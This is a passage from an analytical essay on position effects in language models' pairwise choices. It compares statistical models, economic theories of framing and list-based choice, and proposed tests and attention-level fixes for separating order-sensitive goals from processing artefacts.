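| $1,000 | −9.16 | 1.5% | 0% |
| $3,000 | 1.82 | 99.9% | 4% |
| $10,000 | 13.86 | 100% | 100% |

The chooser's answers would look almost exactly like GPT-4o's, but it isn't indifferent between the car and $3,000, because it would take the money 86% of the time without the position effect. With ten calls in each order, all twenty answers would be "A" about two times in three, so the test probably wouldn't reveal this preference. The slot determines the answer for every amount between about $1,500 and $4,100, but the chooser is indifferent only at $2,500.

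Comparing the car and $3,000 each with a third option, such as a holiday, could show whether GPT-4o is indifferent between them. If it is, it should choose each of them over the holiday equally often. If it prefers the money, it should choose the money over the holiday more often than it chooses the car over the holiday.

### Preferences behind a fixed slot

*Fragile Preferences* tests the same inference by raising the temperature. It asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B which of two colours was best for a child's room, using four sets of colours that differed in quality. At temperature 0, the models chose the same slot at least 98% of the time in all twelve combinations of model and set, which looks like complete indifference.

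At temperature 1, with both orders shown equally often, eight of the twelve combinations showed a statistically significant preference for one colour. Chance alone would produce fewer than one such result on average at the 5% level. The other four combinations might reflect indifference or preferences too weak to detect. In one comparison of résumés, the model chose one candidate 1.5 times as often as the other. *Fragile Preferences* calls a preference "fragile" if it appears at temperature 1 but the slot overrides it at temperature 0.

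Always choosing the same slot isn't sufficient evidence of indifference. If it were, Llama 3.2 3B, which always took the first hotel room, would have been indifferent between prices that differed by up to a factor of two. Reusens and colleagues treat such choices as a positional habit that undermines the estimated trade-offs. The models are small and date from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

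Buchanan and Foster's identical portfolios offer some support for the other side. Most of the open-weight models had unusually large position effects there, which a special rule for ties would explain. But if these models have such a rule, it seems to apply more to exact duplicates than to close calls like the car and $3,000, since the effect changed much less between easy and difficult pairs.

### Three models of the same two numbers

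A weaker version of the hypothesis is that the slot decides when the preference is too small to matter. This can be written as a threshold model and compared with two others:

- **Constant shift.** Position adds b to the log-odds of the first option in every answer.
- **Mixture.** With probability q the chooser takes the first slot regardless of the options. Otherwise it chooses by preference and takes i with probability r.
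- **Threshold.** The chooser takes the better option if the gap is larger than t, and the first slot if it is smaller.

In the mixture model, i wins with probability q + (1 − q)r when it comes first and (1 − q)r when it comes second. The difference is q, so the running example gives q = 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 and r = 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80. The constant-shift model gave a preference of 71% from the same data. Both models fit the two numbers exactly, so we can't tell from this pair alone whether 71% or 80% is the better estimate.

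In one of the two versions of the threshold model, the gap is fixed, so the slot settles every answer within the threshold and none outside it. This version can't produce the running example, where the probabilities of choosing i in the two slots are 90% and 40%. They would have to add up to 100% within the threshold, even if the chooser took the first slot only some of the time, and be equal outside it.

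The other version lets the chooser's impression of the gap vary from answer to answer, as in Thurstone's model. The chooser takes i if the impression is above t, j if it is below −t, and the first slot in between. So when i comes first, it loses only if the impression falls below −t, and when i comes second, it wins only if the impression is above t. With logistic noise, the log-odds of choosing i are

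d + t when i comes first

d − t when i comes second

These are the equations of the constant shift, with t in place of b. A chooser that breaks ties in favour of the first slot and a chooser that is always biased toward it can therefore have identical choice probabilities for every pair, in which case no amount of forced-choice data can separate them. In the running example, t would be 1.301, and the tie-breaking rule would determine half of all answers.

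The mixture can be told apart from both, but only with larger preference gaps. Each cell gives the probability of choosing i when it comes first and when it comes second:

| | d = 0 | d = 2 | d = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant shift or noisy threshold (1.301) | 79%, 21% | 96%, 67% | 99.5%, 93.7% |
| Mixture (q = 0.5) | 75%, 25% | 94%, 44% | 99%, 49% |
| Fixed threshold (1.301) | 100%, 0% | 88%, 88% | 98%, 98% |

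At d = 4, the two orders differ by only 0.06 under the constant shift, but still by 0.50 under the mixture, where even a perfect option can't win from the second slot more often than 1 − q. We can therefore distinguish them by putting an obviously better option in the disfavoured slot. In 20 calls, it should win about 19 times under the shift and about 10 times under the mixture.

The available evidence counts against a large, constant q. GPT-4o took the $10,000 in both orders, but with q = 0.5 it would have taken the car about half the time when the car was "A". Buchanan and Foster found that no model favoured the same slot in both orders when one portfolio was clearly better. That rules out a q above 0.5 for those pairs, but not a smaller one, because with q = 0.3 a clearly better option would still win nearly 70% of the time from the second slot. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) found that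 in questions with many options, changing the order mostly moved the answer among the few options a model already ranked highest. If the model had sometimes ignored the content, it would also have chosen poor options.

The mixture fits some other data better. Żatuchin found that position decided 42% of items when models judged their own text and 41% when they judged another model's. A constant q would produce nearly equal shares. But both figures are averages over four sets of comparisons, and the share for Llama 3.1 70B on its own product descriptions was 72%.

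### Offering a way to decline

If forced choices can't distinguish tie-breaking from bias, an experimenter can let the chooser answer "no preference". Suppose the chooser in the running example has been breaking ties, either because of a noisy threshold or because the slot-following half of a mixture is indifferent. It should then choose i 40% of the time, j 10% and "no preference" 50%, whatever the order. If position instead biases every answer, the percentage choosing i should still change with the order.

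*Utility Engineering* also reported that GPT-4o values lives differently depending on the country. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) responded to this result by testing a neutral option. GPT-4o compared lives in 11 countries, in both directions and three times each. On a five-point scale, it chose the midpoint, "No preference", in every comparison. On a four-point scale without a midpoint, some countries scored higher than others.

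This supports the general idea that a forced choice can create the appearance of a preference. But it doesn't fit well with the claim that averaging over both orders turns indifference into 50–50, because Khan and colleagues averaged over both directions and still found differences between countries on the four-point scale. Either GPT-4o was indifferent and its choices depended on more than the slot, or it had a preference that the neutral option hid.

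A model that always chooses the midpoint may be indifferent, or it may have learned to say that all lives are equal and would choose the midpoint even if it leaned slightly toward one country. It may also choose the midpoint because of its position. In *Fragile Preferences*, GPT-4o-mini always chose the middle colour in one of the sets of three. Khan and colleagues note that they averaged ratings, while *Utility Engineering* calculated exchange rates from fitted utilities, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable.

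*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a more direct test of removing a neutral answer. In some questions, models had to say whether an item was among a person's top choices when a tie in that person's ranking left this undecided. After the researchers removed the option "uncertain", almost all of those answers became "yes". So models can fall back on a default answer when they have no basis for choosing. But concluding that a model has no preference because it gives a default answer requires separate evidence.

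### Improving one option slightly

Another test keeps the forced choice and makes one option a little better. If GPT-4o is exactly indifferent between the car and $3,000, it should prefer $3,100 to the car and choose the money in both orders. If it keeps answering "A", then either it wasn't exactly indifferent before, or something other than preference is determining its answers.

Philosophers use this test to distinguish indifference from incomparability, in which someone ranks neither option above the other, even after one is slightly improved. *Utility Engineering* allows for such "preferential gaps" in principle, but scoring them 50–50 treats them as indifference.

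Raising the amount in steps gives more information than a single improvement. With the car as "A", the invented chooser from the table would answer "A" 96% of the time at $3,000, 84% at $3,500, 57% at $4,000 and 29% at $4,500. A chooser with a fixed threshold would always answer "A" up to some amount and always choose the money above it. GPT-4o's published answers cover only $1,000, $3,000 and $10,000, which are too far apart to show whether the change is gradual or abrupt. Token probabilities would show this best, because they can fall steadily while the most likely answer stays the same.

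### People who choose against the frame

Economists face the same problem when a default or the order of a list changes what people choose. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, work out what such data reveal when each person chooses only once. They call the order or the default a frame and make four assumptions:

- **Separability:** the frame doesn't change what anyone prefers.
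- **Exogeneity:** who sees which frame is unrelated to how they would choose, as when the researcher assigns frames at random.
- **Consistency:** anyone who would choose the same option under both frames prefers that option.
- **Monotonicity:** the frame never pushes anyone in the opposite direction. Here, nobody takes an option only when it comes second.

Suppose the 90% and 40% in the running example come from a large crowd instead of one chooser. When i comes first, 10% of people take j, against the pull of the first slot. By monotonicity, they would also take j if it came first, so they are consistent and prefer j. When i comes second, 40% take i against the pull, so they prefer i. The consistent choosers make up 50% of the crowd, and the share of them who prefer i is

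p2 / (p2 + 1 − p1) = 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80

This is the preference in the mixture model, with the slot-followers now a group of people instead of a share of one chooser's answers.

The other half of the crowd takes whichever option comes first, and its choices reveal nothing about what it prefers. The result for the whole crowd depends on what the analyst assumes about this half:

| Assumption about the people who follow the slot | Share of everyone preferring i |
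|---|---|
| All prefer j | 40% |
| Indifferent, each counted as half | 65% |
| Same preferences as the consistent choosers | 80% |
| All prefer i | 90% |

Without further assumptions, Goldin and Reck can say only that between 40% and 90% of the crowd prefers i. The 65% in the second row is the plain average of the two orders. In a crowd like this one, averaging therefore amounts to treating everyone who follows the slot as indifferent, as *Utility Engineering* hypothesizes. Goldin and Reck exclude indifference by assuming that everyone strictly prefers one option.

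The 80% applies to everyone if some people follow the frame out of a general habit unrelated to their preferences. If people follow the frame when little is at stake for them, the 80% applies to everyone only in special cases, such as when those who prefer i and those who prefer j have equally much at stake. In data on pension plans, Goldin and Reck found that employees who were more sensitive to the default were also more likely to prefer enrolling, so applying the consistent employees' preferences to everyone would have been a mistake.

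The bounds widen if some people favour the second slot. Such people take j when i comes first and i when i comes second, so they look like consistent choosers in both groups. At most 10% of the crowd can favour the second slot, because only 10% take j when i comes first. If all of that 10% do, no consistent chooser prefers j. Allowing for such people, the share of consistent choosers who prefer i is between 80% and 100%, and the share of the whole crowd who prefer i is between 30% and 100%.

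Goldin and Reck also propose a way to learn about the people who follow the frame. It requires something that changes how many people follow the frame but not what they prefer, such as making some of them memorise a ten-digit number before they choose. Suppose a clearer layout changes the running example from 90% and 40% to 85% and 55%. Consistent choices of i rise from 40% to 55% and consistent choices of j from 10% to 15%. Three quarters of the people who stopped following the slot therefore prefer i, so they weren't indifferent. Indifferent people would be expected to split evenly, but so would people whose preferences were evenly divided. The same test could work on a language model, but the analyst would have to show that the new prompt didn't also change the preference.

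### When the crowd is one model

Repeated draws from one model resemble choices by many people, and some assumptions become easier to meet. For example, exogeneity is guaranteed because the researcher sets the order. Consistency and monotonicity are harder to interpret because they concern what the same chooser would have done in the other order. A person's habits and tastes carry over from one order to the other, but it isn't clear what would carry over for a single random draw.

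The answer depends on how the draws are paired. All three rows below have i winning 90% of the time when first and 40% when second:

| | i in both orders | j in both orders | First slot in both | Second slot in both | i's share of consistent choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with fixed habits | 40% | 10% | 50% | 0% | 80% |
| Independent draws | 36% | 6% | 54% | 4% | 86% |
| Draws with the same random number | 30% | 0% | 60% | 10% | 100% |

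In the last row, the software picks "A" whenever a random number between 0 and 1 is below the probability of "A", and it uses the same number in both orders. That probability is 0.90 when i comes first and 0.60 when j does. A number below 0.60 gives "A" both times, a number between 0.60 and 0.90 gives i both times, and a number above 0.90 gives "B" both times.

All three results fall within the bounds of 80% to 100% that Goldin and Reck derive without monotonicity. But the last two rows use the same model and probabilities, so the share of consistent choices depends partly on how the analyst paired the draws. If every draw comes from the same log-odds, no subgroup has its own preferences, and the bounds of 40% to 90% no longer describe the share of choosers who prefer i.

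If the model's preferences vary between draws, the crowd is more than an analogy, and the share of draws that use an ordering with i above j is a real quantity. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* gives some reason to think the preferences do vary, because it reports gains from fitting several orderings. But no single draw can be observed with the pair shown in both orders, so estimating that share still requires an assumption about which draws follow the slot.

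Testing many wordings of a question works better than sampling many answers to one wording. An analyst can write 50 versions of a question, ask each in both orders at temperature 0, and see which versions lead the model to pick the same option twice. The analyst doesn't need to assume monotonicity, because both answers to every wording are known. The result applies only to the wordings the analyst wrote, and those for which the model picks the same slot in both orders still don't show whether it is indifferent.

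## Telling an order-sensitive goal from an artefact

Some choosers care about order itself. A receptionist with one free appointment may give it to whoever asked first, and averaging over both orders would hide that rule.

Order can change a choice for at least four reasons:

- **Value:** the chooser cares about what comes first, as the receptionist does.
- **Evidence:** the chooser takes a high place as a sign of quality, as people often do with search results.
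- **Procedure:** the chooser uses order to search or to break ties, for example by taking the first acceptable option.
- **Artefact:** order affects how the chooser reads or processes the options, and this serves nothing the chooser is pursuing.

Only a chooser of the value type has an order-sensitive goal. Choosers of the evidence and procedure types also use order to pursue a goal, but that goal is not about order.

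### Order in choice theory

Most theories of choice start from a set of options, which has no order. Rubinstein and Salant (2006), in *A model of choice from lists*, start from a list instead. In one of their examples, the chooser ranks options together with their places, so that "i in first place" can beat "j in second place" while "j in first place" beats "i in second place". They illustrate this with a search engine, where a high place suggests relevance, but the same ranking would describe someone who values first place for its own sake. In two other examples, the chooser follows a procedure. One chooser takes the first option that is good enough, or the last if none is. The other keeps one option and replaces it only if the next is better by more than some bonus.

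Suppose that removing an option the chooser didn't pick never changes its choice. As their main result, Rubinstein and Salant prove that such a chooser must rank the options, possibly with ties, and use order only to pick the first or the last of those tied for best. An employer who grades all the candidates and hires the earliest applicant with the highest grade chooses this way.

The result suggests a test in which a hopeless third option is added at the top of the list, moving i and j to second and third place. A chooser that uses order only to break ties would choose between i and j as before, but one that gives a bonus to whatever is first would now give it to the hopeless option, and i's share against j would fall from 90% to 71% in the running example. The test can't distinguish a tie-breaker from someone who values being ahead of a rival. The theorem also assumes choices without randomness,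 and adding a clearly worse option can shift a language model's choices for other reasons, as Buchanan and Foster found with portfolios.

The chooser that takes the first acceptable option also passes this test, because the theorem treats all acceptable options as tied. The chooser isn't necessarily indifferent between them, though. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, point out that it may prefer a later option but stop before reaching it.

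*(A, f)* calls order a frame when it affects choice but is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options, as with the order of candidates on a ballot. It also warns against treating all context as a frame. A matchmaker will rightly judge the same man differently for two different women, because each match is a different outcome. Calling order a frame therefore assumes that order doesn't matter to the chooser, which is the point in dispute.

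In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) suggest separating features of an option from conditions of choice by asking whether a feature would stay the same if someone else made the choice. A red car stays red whoever picks it, so its colour is a feature of the option. By this criterion, a claimant's time of arrival is also a feature of the option, while a claimant's place in one particular prompt is a condition of choice. The distinction isn't always so clear, since top billing on a poster is also a place in a list, and performers care about it whoever designs the poster.

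The meaning of the running example depends on whether order is a condition of choice or part of the option. If order is a condition of choice, Bernheim and Rangel would call i unambiguously better only if the chooser never took j when i was available. Even going by majority choices, i wins in one order and j in the other, so neither is unambiguously better. If order is part of the option, the two results don't conflict, because they compare different things. But then "i in first place" is only ever compared with "j in second place", and the choices offer little guidance about anything else. Bernheim and Rangel give this as a reason for not treating every feature of a question as part of the options.

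### Why one format can't settle the question

The central argument has five steps:

1. A chooser with values over option-and-slot pairs attaches a number to each pair. Its log-odds of choosing the first option are the number for that option in the first slot minus the number for the other option in the second slot.
2. A chooser with an artefact attaches a number to each option alone, and processing then adds a shift that depends on the slot and perhaps on the option. Its log-odds are the difference between the shifted numbers.
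3. Any set of pair values equals some set of option values plus shifts, and any option values plus shifts make a set of pair values.
4. So for every chooser of one type, there is a chooser of the other type with the same probabilities for every question in that format.
5. More answers in the same format only measure those probabilities more precisely.

It follows that choices in one fixed format can't tell a goal from an artefact, however many the analyst collects.

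The running example fits these four pair values:

| | In the first slot | In the second slot |
|---|---|---|
| Option i | 2.197 | 0.896 |
| Option j | 1.301 | 0 |

With i first, the score difference is 2.197 − 0, which gives a 90% probability of choosing i. With i second, it is 0.896 − 1.301 = −0.405, which gives 40%. The 1.301 added to whichever option is first can be read as the value the chooser places on an option being first, or as an artefact added to the options' actual values of 0.896 for i and 0 for j. The table generalises to the option-specific model, which gives each option separate first-slot and second-slot scores and is compatible with either reading.

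A chooser might take being first as evidence of quality and raise its estimate of the first option by 1.301. Or it might follow a rule that keeps the first option unless the second seems better by more than 1.301. With logistic noise, both produce choice rates of 90% and 40%, so these rates alone can't distinguish them.

Buchanan and Foster's position effects varied between pairs of portfolios, and hardly anyone would attribute that to the models having a goal about which portfolio comes first. This suggests that artefacts can vary between pairs, so we can't treat a varying position effect as evidence of a goal by assuming that artefacts have the same size for every pair.

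The proof by Xu and colleagues about answer length showed a similar problem. Salant and Rubinstein give another example, a person who looks at only the first few options in some order of attention and then picks the best of them. If an observer doesn't know how many options the person looked at, swapping the order of attention with the order of preference leaves the relation that explains the choices unchanged.

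The argument covers only one format, though. If the presentation changes, choices that reflect a goal about order should still follow the relevant order, while choices that reflect an artefact should follow the presentation.

### The arrival-time test

Suppose two people, i and j, ask for the last appointment at a clinic, and a model decides who gets it. Each description includes the time the person arrived. The prompts vary who arrived first independently of who comes first in the text, which makes four versions. Let a be the effect of arriving first and b the effect of being listed first:

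log-odds of choosing i = d ± a ± b

The sign of a is positive if i arrived first, and the sign of b is positive if the prompt lists i first. This is the same design as the one that separated slot from label. The table shows how often the model would choose i if the running example came from a first-come goal (a = 1.301), from an artefact of listing (b = 1.301), or from a mixture (a = 0.80, b = 0.50):

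| i arrived | i listed | First-come goal | Artefact | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | First | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| First | Second | 90% | 40% | 77% |
| Second | First | 40% | 90% | 64% |
| Second | Second | 40% | 40% | 40% |

We can tell the three explanations apart only with the middle rows, which would not exist if the list always followed the order of arrival. Twenty calls per prompt would usually be enough to distinguish the two pure cases, since the model would choose i about 18 times under one and 8 times under the other.

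A large a shows that the choices follow stated arrival, but not why. The model may treat early arrival as a sign of greater need. Stating that arrival depended only on the bus timetable would remove that reason for favouring the earlier claimant, but would leave a first-come rule intact. Or the model may use arrival only to break ties, like the employer with equally graded candidates. If the earlier claimant keeps winning with a clearly weaker case, that is evidence against tie-breaking. Losing to a much stronger case doesn't establish tie-breaking, though, because the model might give arrival a modest weight that such a case outweighs.

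The arrival times can also create an artefact. A model that tends to choose smaller numbers would pick 9:00 over 9:20 and appear to follow a first-come rule. Half of the prompts should therefore give each person's waiting time instead, so that the earlier arrival has the larger number.

A value of *a* near zero also needs checking, because the model may have misread the times. Asking it in separate calls who arrived first would show whether it did.

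A position effect in a list without times is compatible with a first-come goal, since a reader might reasonably treat the list as the queue. If the effect disappears once the times are stated, a first-come goal explains both results. If the choices keep following the list when the times contradict it, a first-come goal can't be the reason. The reason could still be a goal about the list itself, such as respect for the printed order of an official waiting list. To test for that goal, the prompt would have to describe the official list in words and present the claimants in a different order.

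Finally, the result applies only to the kind of choice tested. A model that serves claimants in order of arrival may still favour the first of two hotel rooms merely because it is listed first.

### Five further tests

Other changes of format help where arrival times make no sense. The table gives what each explanation predicts for the position effect:

| Change | Value | Evidence | Procedure | Artefact |
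|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say that the order is random | Stays if the slot itself matters, goes if it stood for arrival | Goes | Stays | Stays |
| Describe a different order in words | Follows the words | Follows the words if they seem informative | Follows the listing | Follows the listing |
| Let the chooser arrange the options | Puts the favoured option first | No preference | May put the likely winner first to save effort | No preference |
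| Discount the option in the second slot | Switches at some price | Switches at some price | Switches at some price | Switches at some price |
| Change the labels or the language | Unchanged | Unchanged if a high place means the same | Mostly unchanged | May shrink, grow or reverse |

Each of these tests can mislead.

Brucks and Toubia found that telling GPT-4 the order was random made almost no difference to its order effect. This counts against the explanation that the model treated position as evidence about the options, unless it ignored the statement. But an effect that survives isn't necessarily an artefact. Rubinstein and Salant asked 131 students which three of seven papers they would read as editors of a journal, and told them that the numbering was arbitrary. Paper 1 was on 79% of the lists and paper 5 on 14%, though each would have been on 43% if the choices had been spread evenly.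 The numbering gave the students a quick procedure for deciding what to read.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that position bias in judges can reach 10 to 15 percentage points and recommends instructing a judge not to let the order influence its evaluation. If the effect then shrinks, the judge may have corrected an artefact, or it may have set aside an order-sensitive goal because the prompt told it to.

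If a prompt describes the order in words, those words may have an effect of their own. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a benchmark of logically equivalent questions in which words such as "more" and "less" shifted models' answers toward those words. The word "first" could do the same. Writing "j came after i" in half of the prompts and "i came before j" in the rest would help detect this.

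**Letting the chooser arrange the options.** The question "Should i or j come first?" also names one option first, so it needs to be asked in both orders. A model may also put i first because writers often start with the better option, even if it has no preference about where i appears. A choice about the arrangement also has no special authority. Bernheim and Rangel argue that a choice between two choice situations is just another choice situation, and that treating it as decisive would itself need a justification. Justifying it by a further choice would start an infinite regress.

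**Offering a discount.** Position effects can be expressed in money, as in the hotel experiment, but the conversion works whatever explains the effect. In the running example, if a one-dollar discount moves the log-odds by 0.1, a $13 discount on the second option offsets the advantage of the first slot under all four explanations. A finite price is therefore consistent with either an artefact or a value. A model that chooses the first option whatever the discount is also ambiguous, because it could be following a strict first-come rule or always answering "A".

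Charging a separate fee for the first position is more informative. The experimenter tells the chooser that it will receive i in any case and asks whether it would pay $5 to have i listed first. Only a chooser that values the position has a reason to pay. A model could still accept because it tends to say "yes", so the experimenter should also ask whether it would rather keep the $5 and have i listed second.

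*Beyond Early-Token Bias* (2025) finds that position effects differ between models and languages and aren't always strongest for the earliest text. If a model's lean towards one position reverses when the text is translated, a stable goal is hard to accept as the explanation. But translation also changes the length of the text, the model's competence and perhaps the queueing customs reflected in its training data, any of which could affect a real goal. And an artefact of the model's architecture might well survive translation.

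Another possibility is to ask again later. Salant and Siegel (2018), in *Contracts with Framing*, argue that a frame at the point of sale probably makes a product more attractive only temporarily. Asking again is hard to set up with a language model. If the first answer is still in the conversation, the model may repeat it to stay consistent, and if it isn't, the second question is just a new one.

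The tests fail in different ways, so combining them gives stronger evidence than any one alone. An effect is very likely an artefact if it follows the listed order even when the stated times contradict it, persists when the order is described as random, and reverses in another language.

### Where position effects come from

For language models, researchers can also study the mechanism. Its main component is attention, which lets each token gather information from others. In most models, a causal mask limits each token to information from itself and earlier tokens, and a position encoding marks each token's position. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, argue that order enters the computation only through these two parts, because the rest of the model processes a token the same way wherever it is. They had Llama 3 8B answer questions from 20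 documents, only one of which contained the answer. The mask generally favoured documents near the start, far from the question, and the encoding favoured documents close to the question.

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) explains why the influence of early tokens grows with depth. Early tokens feed into all later ones, and each further layer draws on tokens that already contain that early information. Position encodings that favour nearby text offset this only in part. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) treats the attention mask as a graph with arrows running from each token to the later ones, so paths lead from the first token to every other token but never back to it.

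This account concerns the flow of information, and it doesn't predict which option wins. Zhang and colleagues also fitted position effects for the three summary judges whose flips leaned toward the second slot (doubled here to match b):

| Judge | Position effect b | First-slot share for equal summaries |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.22 | 45% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −1.14 | 24% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −4.70 | 1% |

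A stronger influence from early text could still be part of the explanation, because close attention to the first summary may also expose its faults. But if these models all use a causal mask, as most do, the mask alone can't explain why one is nearly neutral and another almost always picks the second slot. The difference most likely comes from training, and *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* also attributes position bias partly to training data.

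#### A model that reads both options symmetrically

Wang and colleagues use their analysis to remove the position effect without retraining. Their method, PINE, changes the attention calculation in three ways:

- The options can draw on each other in both directions, while the words within each option keep their order.
- For each option, the method calculates how strongly it attends to the others before any position encoding, averaged over their length.
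- It then assigns positions by these scores, with the most relevant text closest, so the original order of the options plays no part.

If every layer does this, the output is provably the same for both orders. In a pilot, summing the attention scores instead of averaging them replaced the position bias with a length bias. On a benchmark where judges compare pieces of reasoning, PINE improved results by 8 to 10 percentage points, and Llama 3 70B overtook an August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

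In the running example, PINE would make b exactly zero. It could also change d from 0.896, because the model would process the options differently. The model's answer would no longer depend on order, but it might differ from the one the original model would have given without its position effect.

#### Judges trained for consistency

The other route is to train the judge. *FairJudge* (2026) first trains a judge on pairs of better and worse judgments to reduce biases unrelated to content, then rewards judgments that stay stable across evaluation settings. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* describes a 2025 method by Whitehouse and colleagues that rewards a judge for reaching the correct verdict and for giving the same verdict in both orders. The reward for correctness is needed because a judge could be perfectly consistent by always choosing the longer answer.

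### What removing the effect shows

Removing a position effect with a technical change doesn't show that it was an artefact. A goal about the listing also needs information about the listing, which has to enter through the mask or the encoding, and PINE blocks that information under all four explanations. If the receptionist could no longer see who came in first, the first-come rule would disappear from the choices, but that wouldn't show that the receptionist had never cared about it. Wang and colleagues apply their method to texts "presumed to be position-invariant", so they assume that order is irrelevant, and their results can't establish it.

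The gain in accuracy is better evidence for the artefact explanation for judges on that benchmark. If the right answer doesn't depend on order, and a judge is more accurate without access to order, then order wasn't helping it find right answers. A model's own preferences have no answer key, so no similar gain can show that order was useless to the model.

PINE would be more informative combined with the arrival-time test. Each claimant's description, including the arrival time, would form one block of text. The altered model can't use the order of the blocks, but it can still read the times. If the gap d stays the same, a model with a first-come goal would choose i 90% of the time when i arrived first and 40% when i arrived second, wherever i appears. A model with only an artefact would choose i 71% of the time in all four versions. The same test should be run on the original model to show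 whether its choices followed the times before the change.

Removal by training is harder to interpret. Buchanan and Foster's fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 8B nearly removed the position effect and installed a chosen risk attitude in the same process, so an effect isn't necessarily an artefact just because training can change it. A reward for consistency would work against a goal of favouring whichever option is listed first as much as against a processing error. The retrained judge may also be consistent only in the format used for training, which is a reason to test it in another.

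Bernheim and Rangel describe when evidence other than the choices themselves should count. Suppose someone chooses x when the options are described aloud, but y when part of the description is in writing. If the room was dark, the choice of y deserves less weight, because the person probably didn't know what the options were. The equivalent for a language model is to ask it what each option contains, with the options in both orders. If it often misreports the option in the second slot but not the one in the first, its choices rest partly on a mistake about the options, which is good evidence of an artefact. Knowing that the model gets information about order through the causal mask isn't the same kind of evidence, because an order-sensitive goal would use that information too.
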